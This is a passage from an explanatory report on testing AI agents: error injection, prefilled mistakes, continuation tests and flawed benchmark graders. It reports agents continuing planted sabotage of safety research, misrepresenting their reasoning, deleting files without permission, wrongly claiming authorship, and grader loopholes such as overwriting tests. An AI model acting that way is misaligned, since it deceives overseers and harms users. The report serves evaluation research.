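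The training mostly failed anyway. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models half-finished solutions that ended in either a synthetic or a natural error. In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99 percent of the synthetic errors but only 40 percent of the natural ones, while the Gemma model noticed 83 percent and 20 percent. The gap was even larger for Qwen in Sudoku, where it noticed 94 percent of the synthetic errors and 8 percent of the natural ones. However, Wu and colleagues report the check for exact copies only for multiplication.

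A likely reason is that a natural error depends on the problem the model is solving. A model that gets a particular sum wrong may get it wrong again when it checks. In a quarter of the multiplications where Qwen failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake. The program, by contrast, inserts errors at random places, including many where the model would have been right and can easily detect the error.

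An evaluator who injects an error into an agent's own reasoning may therefore overestimate how well the agent corrects itself. Injecting a wrong price into a tool's output is less of a problem, because natural tool errors also come from outside the model. The models in this experiment have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current agents, so the size of the gap may differ in those agents.

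### Copying the mix of natural errors

Even if each injected error resembles a natural one, the errors may not occur in natural proportions. Kong and colleagues spread their fourteen failure modes almost evenly so that none would dominate the training data. Each accounts for between 6 and 9 percent of the 24,843 injected errors. The average run contains 2.6 injected errors, and in one four-agent system the manipulator targeted an average of 3.6 agents. Natural failures probably seldom involve so many errors at once.

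*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the October 2026 paper that introduced MCP-Injector, tried to copy the natural mix. The researchers collected discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents and filtered them down to 57,240. GPT-4o then sorted the threads by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted. About three quarters weren't about failures at all. Another 13,824 described an identifiable type of failure with a known persistence, and each combination of the two received a weight:

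weight = threads with this combination / 13,824

An error message that came back on every call was described in 9,075 threads, so this combination makes up 65.6 percent of the mix. Error messages of all kinds make up 71.2 percent, delays and missing responses 9.7 percent, and wrong or malformed content 19.1 percent. Well-formed responses with wrong content, which the hand-made mix in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves out, make up 13.7 percent.

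The researchers ran two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses on 25 tasks. Injecting errors from this mix cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The two models scored similarly without errors, and the larger one kept no larger share of its score when errors were injected. It also finished fewer of the runs with injected errors (91.1 percent versus 95.6 percent). These results don't rule out a benefit from size, because the uncertainty allows for a modest effect in either direction and the larger model encountered more injected errors per run (4.6 versus 3.9).

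#### What people report

The main weakness of the mix is that it comes from bug reports. People report a bug when it keeps happening and they can describe how to reproduce it. If a tool times out once and works on the second try, hardly anyone reports it. In the mined mix, 91.3 percent of errors are permanent, 8.0 percent are intermittent and 0.75 percent are transient. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call the mix a stress profile. In its defence, they note that 61.4 percent of 520 software faults from NASA missions were reliably reproducible, but that is well below the mix's 91.3 percent.

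The bias matters a lot to a developer deciding whether an agent should repeat failed calls. Repeating calls looked very effective in AgentCheck, where each error happened only once, but most errors in MCP-Injector's mix would happen again when the call was repeated. A company can find its actual mix of errors in its own logs, which include the brief failures that nobody reports.

The errors that occur in a test may not match the intended mix, even if that mix was carefully measured. Intermittent and transient errors had a combined weight of almost 9 percent, but they accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 errors that occurred in the experiment. A permanent error recurs on every later call, and the schedule for intermittent errors made them occur far less often than the threads suggested.

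The method of injection also affects the mix of failures, so two teams could inject errors into the same functions and reach different conclusions about how the system fails. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* compared a rule-based fault injector with two language models on the same 37 functions of OpenStack, a cloud computing system. The language models' faults caused more visible crashes and more failures tied to particular workflows, while the rule-based faults caused more silent corruption. The result also depended on where the fault was. OpenStack's storage service often kept an error from spreading when its computing service would let it through.

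### Whether the ranking holds

Mutation testing suggests that artificial errors can be useful even if they differ from real ones, as long as the same abilities help with both. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) checked this for agents that trace faults in company data. In a typical case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier is using the previous day's exchange rates. The agent has to find that table without an error message.

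Most of the faults in DataTrace are injected, but Kwok and colleagues also looked for natural ones in public code repositories. They kept an incident only if the problem appeared in the version before the repair and disappeared in the version after it. They made two comparisons, each with three models, and measured how often each model named the right cause.

| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Natural faults |
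|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 natural incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The order of the models is the same on injected and natural faults in both comparisons. This happened although the faults themselves had nothing in common. For the ten incidents, Kwok and colleagues measured the difference in fault families with the total variation distance:

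TV = ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of family i among the injected and the natural faults. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no family occurs in both sets. The measured distance was 1. The injected faults included renamed columns, duplicate records and wrong links between tables. In the natural incidents, the database query almost always ran properly but didn't calculate what its author had intended.

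It is encouraging that the ranking stayed the same despite such a large difference, but with only three models, a random ranking would match one time in six. The models also differ widely in ability, and almost any reasonable test would put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4o mini. A company is more likely to be choosing between two models of similar strength, where agreement between rankings is harder to achieve and more useful.

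Close rankings can easily change with the mix of injected faults. When answers counted only if they were correct and the model had looked at enough of the evidence, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 53.1 to 39.8 percent overall and by 100 to 23 percent on duplicate records. But in the few cases where a rule to keep records unique was missing, GLM-5.2 led by 100 to 67 percent, so a different mix of faults could have reversed the overall ranking.

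Kong and colleagues made a similar comparison with 24 models and model variants, but asked them to diagnose failures rather than avoid them. Scores on synthetic and natural runs had a linear correlation of 0.71 for naming the agent at fault and 0.74 for naming the type of error. For naming both together, the correlation was close to zero on one measure and weak on another.

The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Five of the 24 entries are versions of one very small model that was poor at naming the agent on both sets. Without those five, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.37 for naming the agent and 0.52 for naming the type. Some of the remaining models had also trained on the synthetic runs. The synthetic failures can separate very weak models from the rest, but they are much less reliable for ranking the others.

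### Uses that survive a mismatch

The safest use of injected errors is to compare how an agent handles the same error with and without a fix. If an agent repeats a false flight confirmation in 20 of 30 runs, but in only 2 of 30 after a developer adds a step to recheck the reservation, then the fix works on that error. This conclusion doesn't depend on how common false confirmations are in real booking systems or in the library. The injected error only has to resemble the natural one in whatever the fix relies on. Rechecking the reservation, for example, helps only if the reservation record is correct when the confirmation is false.

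A planted error can also show that a weakness exists. In SSCBench, for example, agents always accepted a return date earlier than the outbound flight. This weakness is worth fixing if a real system could ever return such a date, and a single case in the logs is enough to show that it could.

Comparing an agent's new version with its old one on the same planted errors works for similar reasons, unless developers have trained or tuned the new version on those errors. In that case, it may have learned the style of the planted errors, as the models of Kong and colleagues did. A better score is then weak evidence that the agent handles natural errors better, and the developers need to test it on natural errors that they haven't used.

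A ranking of different agents is less reliable. It deserves some trust if one agent is well ahead on nearly every type of error, but very little if the lead depends on one or two types.

If injected faults don't resemble natural ones, results on them can't reliably estimate failure rates in use. In the larger DataTrace comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 31 percent of injected faults but only 3 percent of natural ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 59 percent of injected faults and 95 percent of natural ones. The injected results overestimate the first model's miss rate on natural faults and underestimate the second's, so no single correction factor could fix both estimates.

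Weighting each type of error by how common it is can't correct a forecast from injected faults if the library lacks the types that matter. With a total variation distance of 1, every natural fault belongs to a family that the evaluator never injected, so the evaluator has no failure rates to weight. The evaluator has to collect natural cases of those families first. Comparing the versions before and after a repair, as Kwok and colleagues did, is a practical way to collect them. In their case, 40 incidents were enough to show how wrong a forecast from the injected faults would have been.

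## Errors written into the agent's own earlier steps

Many natural errors are the agent's own, such as misreading a date or canceling the wrong booking. A test with a broken tool can show whether an agent trusts outside information too readily, but not whether it notices and repairs its own mistakes or stops once it has started doing something it shouldn't.

Prefilling a mistake is quicker than waiting for the agent to make it, since a good agent may need hundreds of runs to make a particular one. The evaluator writes a faulty step, places it in the record as if the model had produced it, and lets the model continue. This is possible because a language model retains nothing from earlier calls. Before each step, the harness gives it the record again, with labels that show which parts came from the user, the tools and the model.

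In the Mia Li scenario, the evaluator could add a step to the record in which the agent cancels another of her reservations. The harness should carry out this cancellation so that the database matches the record and the agent has a real problem to discover. If the evaluator edits only the record, the agent will find the other reservation intact when it looks and will have good reason to doubt the record.

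Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes two forms of prefilling. Full-turn prefill adds complete earlier messages. Partial-turn prefill gives the model an unfinished message to complete. Anthropic considers the partial form more powerful and hasn't made it generally available to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 and newer models. The full form is enough for most tests of agents, since an agent's earlier steps are complete messages.

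### The same error with two authors

The method goes back at least to 2023, when Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's conclusion depends on the steps it writes down. If a mistake in the third step changes the answer, the model was probably using that step. A model that followed the mistake to a wrong answer therefore gave evidence of faithful reasoning here, although the same run would count as a failure in a test of self-correction.

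*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that leaves an error uncorrected lacks the knowledge to correct it or has the knowledge but fails to use it. The test puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the test starts the model's reply with the statement that the answer is 3. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge.

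The blind spot measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's) / (share corrected when the error is the user's)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60 percent of problems when the error is the user's, and in 24 percent when it is the model's own. Then the blind spot is

1 − 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.6

A value of 1 means that the model never corrects itself, and 0 means that the author makes no difference.

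Tsui tested 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. Their average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The benchmark has three sets of problems: trivial questions with slips such as 1 + 1 = 3, school word problems with mistakes written by GPT-4.1, and harder maths problems with real mistakes from a language model's solutions. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer.

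| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

In the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so these scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. A developer adding it to an agent would have to test that too.

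The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected itself 97.6 percent of the time, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each did so 0.4 percent of the time. The ratio can also be misleading on its own, because a model with a larger blind spot can have a smaller gap between how often it corrects the user's errors and how often it corrects its own. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 0.89 on the harder problems, but it corrected only 18.1 percent of those errors when they were the user's, so the gap is 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, has a smaller blind spot of 0.57 on the trivial questions but a gap of 57 points. It makes sense to report both correction rates along with the ratio.

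Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary collections of example answers that Tsui examined, the typical answer contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". The typical answer has 30 of these words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent.

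Models that reason at length corrected their own errors nearly as often as the user's, and some did so slightly more often. Across the three sets of problems, Qwen3-14B recovered from its planted errors 11.7 percent of the time with reasoning switched off and 84.3 percent with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the recovery rate to 86.8 percent. The reasoning models in this comparison date from 2025, so these results may not apply to their successors.

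The design limits how far the result applies to agents. The model starts a new reply when the error is the user's, but has to continue the reply containing the error when the error is its own. The two versions therefore differ in the error's position as well as its authorship, and Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship. An agent usually encounters its old mistakes in a finished message, followed by tool results or a customer's answer. Because it then starts a new reply, as the model does with the user's errors, its blind spot could be smaller than 64.5 percent.

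### Mistakes the model really made

Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. The blind-spot formula can't be used here, because the models had by definition corrected none of these errors when they made them. When the errors were presented as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the type of problem.

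If a model corrects an error when it is presented as the user's but not when it is presented as the model's own, the model had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it corrects the error in neither case, the cause is unclear, because it may not have recognised the error. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2 percent of the mistakes planted in school word problems when they were presented as the user's, but only 4.3 percent of its own mistakes on one set of maths problems. Some of this gap is due to the problems differing in difficulty, but Wu and colleagues also found a large gap between synthetic and natural errors on the same kind of problem.

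Planting an error is therefore a good test of whether a model uses what it knows, but it doesn't reliably show how many of its own mistakes an agent will correct in real use.

### Whether the model accepts the planted text as its own

All of this assumes that the model treats the planted text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or changed. This is a narrower ability than recognising a test, since a model might identify a scenario as artificial and still treat every step as its own.

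Wang and colleagues needed to plant text that a model might plausibly have written. A model might reject a harmful statement because it was harmful, without detecting that the text wasn't its own, so they used everyday preferences instead, such as tea or coffee, or indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model seven rewordings of each of 1,527 questions and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

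They then planted, in the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier message, text that argued for the option the model doesn't prefer. The user then asked for a final choice when the text was in an earlier message. They measured resistance, where the model ends up moving away from the planted position, and detection, where it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether all the earlier text was its own.

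Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these planted texts, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had really written. Wang and colleagues combine the two figures into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of planted texts that the model disowns and the share of untouched texts that it accepts. With 35 percent detection and no false alarms, that is

(35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5 percent

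and a model that always claims the text as its own scores 50.

Detection and resistance often came apart:

| Where the planted text was | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier message | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detecting planted text and resisting it depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the planted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. An agent may therefore abandon a planted plan because it prefers another, or follow one despite knowing that the plan isn't its own.

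The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to agents, because a planted step is normally a complete earlier message. The nine percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues didn't let the model reason before it answered the question about authorship. When they let it reason first, or explained in detail how planted text works, balanced accuracy for earlier messages rose from near 50 to about 70 percent. Opus 4.5 detected text planted in its reasoning 95 percent of the time under the most favourable conditions.

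Opus 4.5's explanations show how much detection depends on the test. When it detected planted text in its reasoning, it pointed to an odd structure 97 percent of the time, mostly a visible marker that opens a block of reasoning. Wang and colleagues had to use that marker because they couldn't plant text in the model's real hidden reasoning. When it detected a planted earlier message, it cited a contradiction between that message and its final choice in half of its explanations. That contradiction exists only if the model has already reversed its position, so a question asked at the end partly measures whether the model detected its own reversal.

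Wang and colleagues also tried high-stakes questions on topics such as seeking power and everyday morals. With text planted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 percent of the time, up from 48.7 percent on the everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent. Across all 493 cases of resistance, it almost never said that someone else had written the text. It blamed the question or apologised for the text as its own mistake, in one case saying that it had been "overthinking" the matter. This is the best evidence for using planted errors, because a test of self-repair needs the model to accept the mistake as its own and correct it, as Opus 4.5 did here.

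### Continuing a bad course of action

Evaluators also use prefilling to test conduct. In a continuation test, the evaluator gives the agent a record in which it has already started doing something wrong, then observes what the agent does next. This situation is hard to create otherwise, because a well-behaved model may never start the wrongdoing itself.

Wang and colleagues built a test from 500 synthetic records of agents that sabotage research, access data without permission or copy a model's weights elsewhere. One model wrote the records, and another, Claude Sonnet 4, sent them back for rewriting until they looked realistic. The researchers cut each record off late in the misconduct and had the model under test produce the next step. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether that step continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

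GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the error in about 94 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76 percent and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58 percent. Models admitted the error far less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48 percent of cases, and most models in fewer than 10 percent. This matters because an agent that returns to its task without admitting the error leaves the damage in place and the user unaware of it.

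After the extra step, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied producing them in 88 percent of cases. If it had already recognised the misconduct as someone else's, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act after its own misconduct, and the test makes it look safer than it is.

But the 88 percent figure has no control for false alarms, which would require a supply of records in which Opus 4.5 really had sabotaged research, and no such supply exists. The model may answer "not me" to any record of serious misconduct, or may do so because the question mentions inserted messages. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single messages in harmless and harmful conversations and asked models to continue the conversations. The models almost never remarked on the replaced message, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever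 did so unprompted.

#### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

For controls, Wang and colleagues used harmless records, which the models could produce themselves. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out office tasks and chatted with users. The researchers asked each model about its own records and those of others. With the same question wording, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0 percent on the bug fixes and 52.3 percent on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41.0 percent on the bug fixes and 74.0 percent on the chats. If either model could recognise its own work in general, its results wouldn't vary so much with the type of record.

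Some models tended to take credit for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it had written a successful bug fix that was actually by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the bug fixes, including most of its own successful ones. If the test hadn't included the model's own fixes as controls, Opus 4.6 would have seemed excellent at detecting planted text.

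The testing software also left traces. When it saved and reloaded messages from GPT-5.2, it added a hidden tag with an identification code to the end of each one. The tags were in the raw text sent to the model but not in the viewer that researchers use to read records. Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for answering "not me". Removing them shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on the chats. On the bug fixes, its answers shifted 8.5 points in the other direction, but that is only 4 of 47 records and may be chance.

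### Continuation tests before a release

Companies now use these tests to assess new models. Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview records in which an agent had already taken small steps to compromise AI safety research. An early version of the model continued the attempt in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output misrepresented its reasoning in 65 percent of cases. The figures for the other two models were 5 and 8 percent.

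The same testers never saw Mythos Preview begin such an attempt on its own. Anthropic cautions that the continuation rate isn't a direct proxy for behaviour in use, because a model would first have to start compromising research. Multiplying the 7 percent by an estimate of how often models start such attempts wouldn't give a reliable rate either. A model that starts an attempt itself presumably has some inclination to finish it, so it may continue far more often than one that finds the attempt in its record.

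The result is still useful because an agent may inherit a compromised record from another agent or a hostile user, and a company would want it to stop and report the problem. Anthropic said it was disappointed by the result but regards the weakness as fairly narrow. Its automated audits also measure susceptibility to planted messages. Anthropic reports that its later model, Claude Sonnet 5, did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on prefill susceptibility, although most other measures of alignment improved.

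Another test in the Mythos Preview report uses real steps rather than invented ones. Anthropic found real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive in sessions from either model, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. Selection may be one reason, because each session was chosen for a point where one model behaved badly, which counts against that model when it tries again. Using sessions from both models at least makes this effect visible.

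### Making planted steps more informative

The advantage of planting an error is that every model gets the same one at the same point, so differences between models can't come from one having made an easier mistake. The disadvantage is that a model may treat the planted step as someone else's, and the 88 percent figure suggests that this could be common for flagrant misconduct. This objection is weaker for a subtle mistake in ordinary work, since few models remark on such text unless asked.

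The evaluator can measure how well the objection applies to a given test. The easiest improvement is to match the model's style. Wang and colleagues had each model write its own planted text, imitating five of its real answers. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34 to 6 percent for text planted in the reasoning, from 35 percent to zero at the start of the answer, and from 9 percent to zero in earlier messages. Resistance fell too, but by less. For an agent, the evaluator could take a step from a clean run and change only the part that has to be wrong, such as the reservation number. The evaluator should also read the raw text the model receives, because hidden tags don't show up anywhere else.

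Evaluators need unaltered records as controls. These should come from the same model in the same harness and include failures as well as successes, because some models classify their own failed work as not theirs. If a model classifies 40 percent of planted records and 35 percent of its own records this way, it is barely distinguishing between them.

Evaluators should report error detection as a separate result. To measure it, they should use a separate copy of the record that stops at the planted step, and ask the agent there whether it notices an error. That way the question can't influence the agent's behaviour in the original run, and the agent can't use its own later change of course as a clue.

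Dropping every run in which the agent detects that the step was planted can also mislead. Suppose an agent detects this in 40 of 100 runs and repairs the mistake in 36 of them, then repairs it in 18 of the other 60. The repair rate is 54 percent over all the runs and 30 percent without the detected ones. The first rate may be too high because the agent treated the detected steps as someone else's. The second may be too low because an agent that reads its record carefully is more likely both to detect that a step was planted and to notice that it is wrong. Reporting both rates gives readers a reasonable idea of the uncertainty.

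The best way to check results from planted mistakes is to compare them with results from natural ones. The evaluator can search the agent's past runs for steps where it went wrong, cut the record just after each one, and let the agent continue several times. These are mistakes the agent really makes, and it has no planted text to detect. But someone has to find the mistakes first, and a different agent given the same records would again be reading steps it didn't write.

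## How runs are graded and how graders are tested

Finding an agent's mistakes in past runs requires a grader that can recognise them, and graders make mistakes themselves. When Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results, the model scored 42 percent. A researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results varied too much to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 percent.

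### State checks, step checks and model judges

Checking only the final state lets an agent choose its own route, but it can't tell a correct refusal from doing nothing. In τ-bench's original airline set, 38 percent of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that only sends empty replies passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38 percent beats the 35 percent of an agent based on GPT-4o. (It would fail Mia Li's task, which requires a cancellation.)

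A grader could close this gap by also checking the agent's steps, such as requiring it to look up the ticket before refusing. But a step can appear in the record without having its intended effect. One attack in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, extracts information from a database by making it pause whenever a guess about the data is right. The grader searched the database's log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

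Step checks can also fail good runs. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. For example, a grader that requires the agent to look up the customer's profile will fail an agent that got the reservation number by asking the customer.

A language model acting as judge can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. It does badly when success depends on something the conversation doesn't show. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters whether τ-bench runs had succeeded, and it called 99 percent of them failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge that marked every run as failed would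 have been right 90 percent of the time. The model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones. A successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a person as a failed one, and only the database shows the difference.

A stronger judge might do better, but its accuracy still has to be measured. The fabrication rates in RetryRealistic, for instance, depend on a model's labels.

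### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks and based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the problems they found. It has two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a run passes if and only if the agent succeeded. The impossible airline tasks lack task validity, because an agent can pass them without knowing anything about ticket rules. The search for SLEEP lacks outcome validity.

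To meet the first requirement, developers should clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, freeze any outside resources, and prove that each task is possible by writing a program that solves it. The items for outcome validity depend on the grading method. A text match should accept equivalent wordings, distinguish an answer from its negation, and reject a response that lists every possible answer. A state check should cover records that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. Developers who use a model judge should show that it is accurate and consistent. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and comparison with simple baselines.

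Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They later used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which wasn't one of the ten.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Size |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | 100% with no task solved |
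| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | Score 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. But anyone could list the archive's files and overwrite them without the password, so an agent could replace every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1.

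The sizes in the table measure different things. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that had passed, and the 28 points for OSWorld come from a real agent's score. The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are what a cheating or idle agent could get, so an honest agent's published score may have been about right. Subtracting 38 points from every τ-bench airline score would be wrong, since an agent that makes a forbidden change fails the impossible tasks. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately is more informative.

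### A second look at 150 failures

The checklist identifies ways grades can go wrong, but doesn't show how often they do. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues measured this for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They took 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and asked whether each failure was really the agent's.

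Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. The final labels for those 104 runs came from the people, by majority vote where the groups disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the labels the models had agreed on.

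| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Good run rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3 percent) were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the text match rejected its answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a bot check. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

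The share of verdicts judged wrong depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, it ranged from 7.7 percent by Claude's labels to 20.2 percent by those of one human group. These were mostly the harder cases, so disagreement is not surprising. The available evidence also affected the labels. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

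Wrong rejections matter more as agents improve. If a grader wrongly rejects 4 of every 100 runs, those 4 are a tenth of the recorded failures for an agent with 40, but two fifths for an agent with 10. Dong and colleagues didn't check any recorded successes, so their study doesn't show how often these benchmarks pass bad runs.

### Planted errors as an answer key

Developers also want a grader that can find the step where a run went wrong. To test such a grader, an evaluator needs runs whose faulty step is already known. People can find that step by reading failed runs, or the evaluator can plant an error at a chosen step and use that step as the correct answer.

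Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, took the first approach. It contains 184 natural failures of multi-agent systems. In each one, people marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched the right table at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six.

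*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every error in a run and identify its type. Four annotators with experience in software engineering found 841 errors in 148 runs, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each run. Some of the errors were provoked, because the coding agent's instructions included output limits and other constraints intended to cause mistakes. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type of the error right 18.3 percent of the time on research tasks and 5.0 percent on coding tasks. Some records were too long for the models to read. These results date from May 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

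*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, covering 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error. It was able to grow to this size because it injects errors deliberately. The software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains models to find faulty steps, the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure. This is good evidence that the injected error caused the failure.

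Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested three current models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) on Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. When a model read the whole run and named the faulty step, it was right 15 to 18 percent of the time on Who&When and 68 to 72 percent on the Pro runs. DeFA, which maps how each step uses earlier ones and then traces suspicious steps through that map, raised accuracy to 49 to 53 percent on Who&When and 76 to 80 percent on the Pro runs.

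Exact-match scores on Who&When understate how well the models do, because many wrong answers are close to the marked step. Counting answers within one step of it as correct raises the simple method's score to about 46 percent.

Zhao and colleagues declined to treat the planted faults in CatchBench as evidence, and also included 126 of Who&When's natural failures. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2 percent of these, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing. In later repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 percent. The best of the three models in Deng and colleagues' tests scored only 17.9 percent with the simple method. Zhao and colleagues left out 58 runs from the other part of Who&When, but that can't explain the whole difference. Deng and colleagues' best model named 33 steps correctly, and even if all 33 were among the 126 runs, it would have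 scored only 26 percent on them. The choice of model and the way it receives the run must therefore matter a good deal.

Some natural failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failed τ-bench runs, looking for an action that made the correct final database unreachable, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. They label those runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. As a result, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their τ-bench runs, but close to chance on the failures where replay had confirmed a decisive step. A grader's score should therefore come with the score of a rule that uses only a step's position.

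### Clues that give away a planted step

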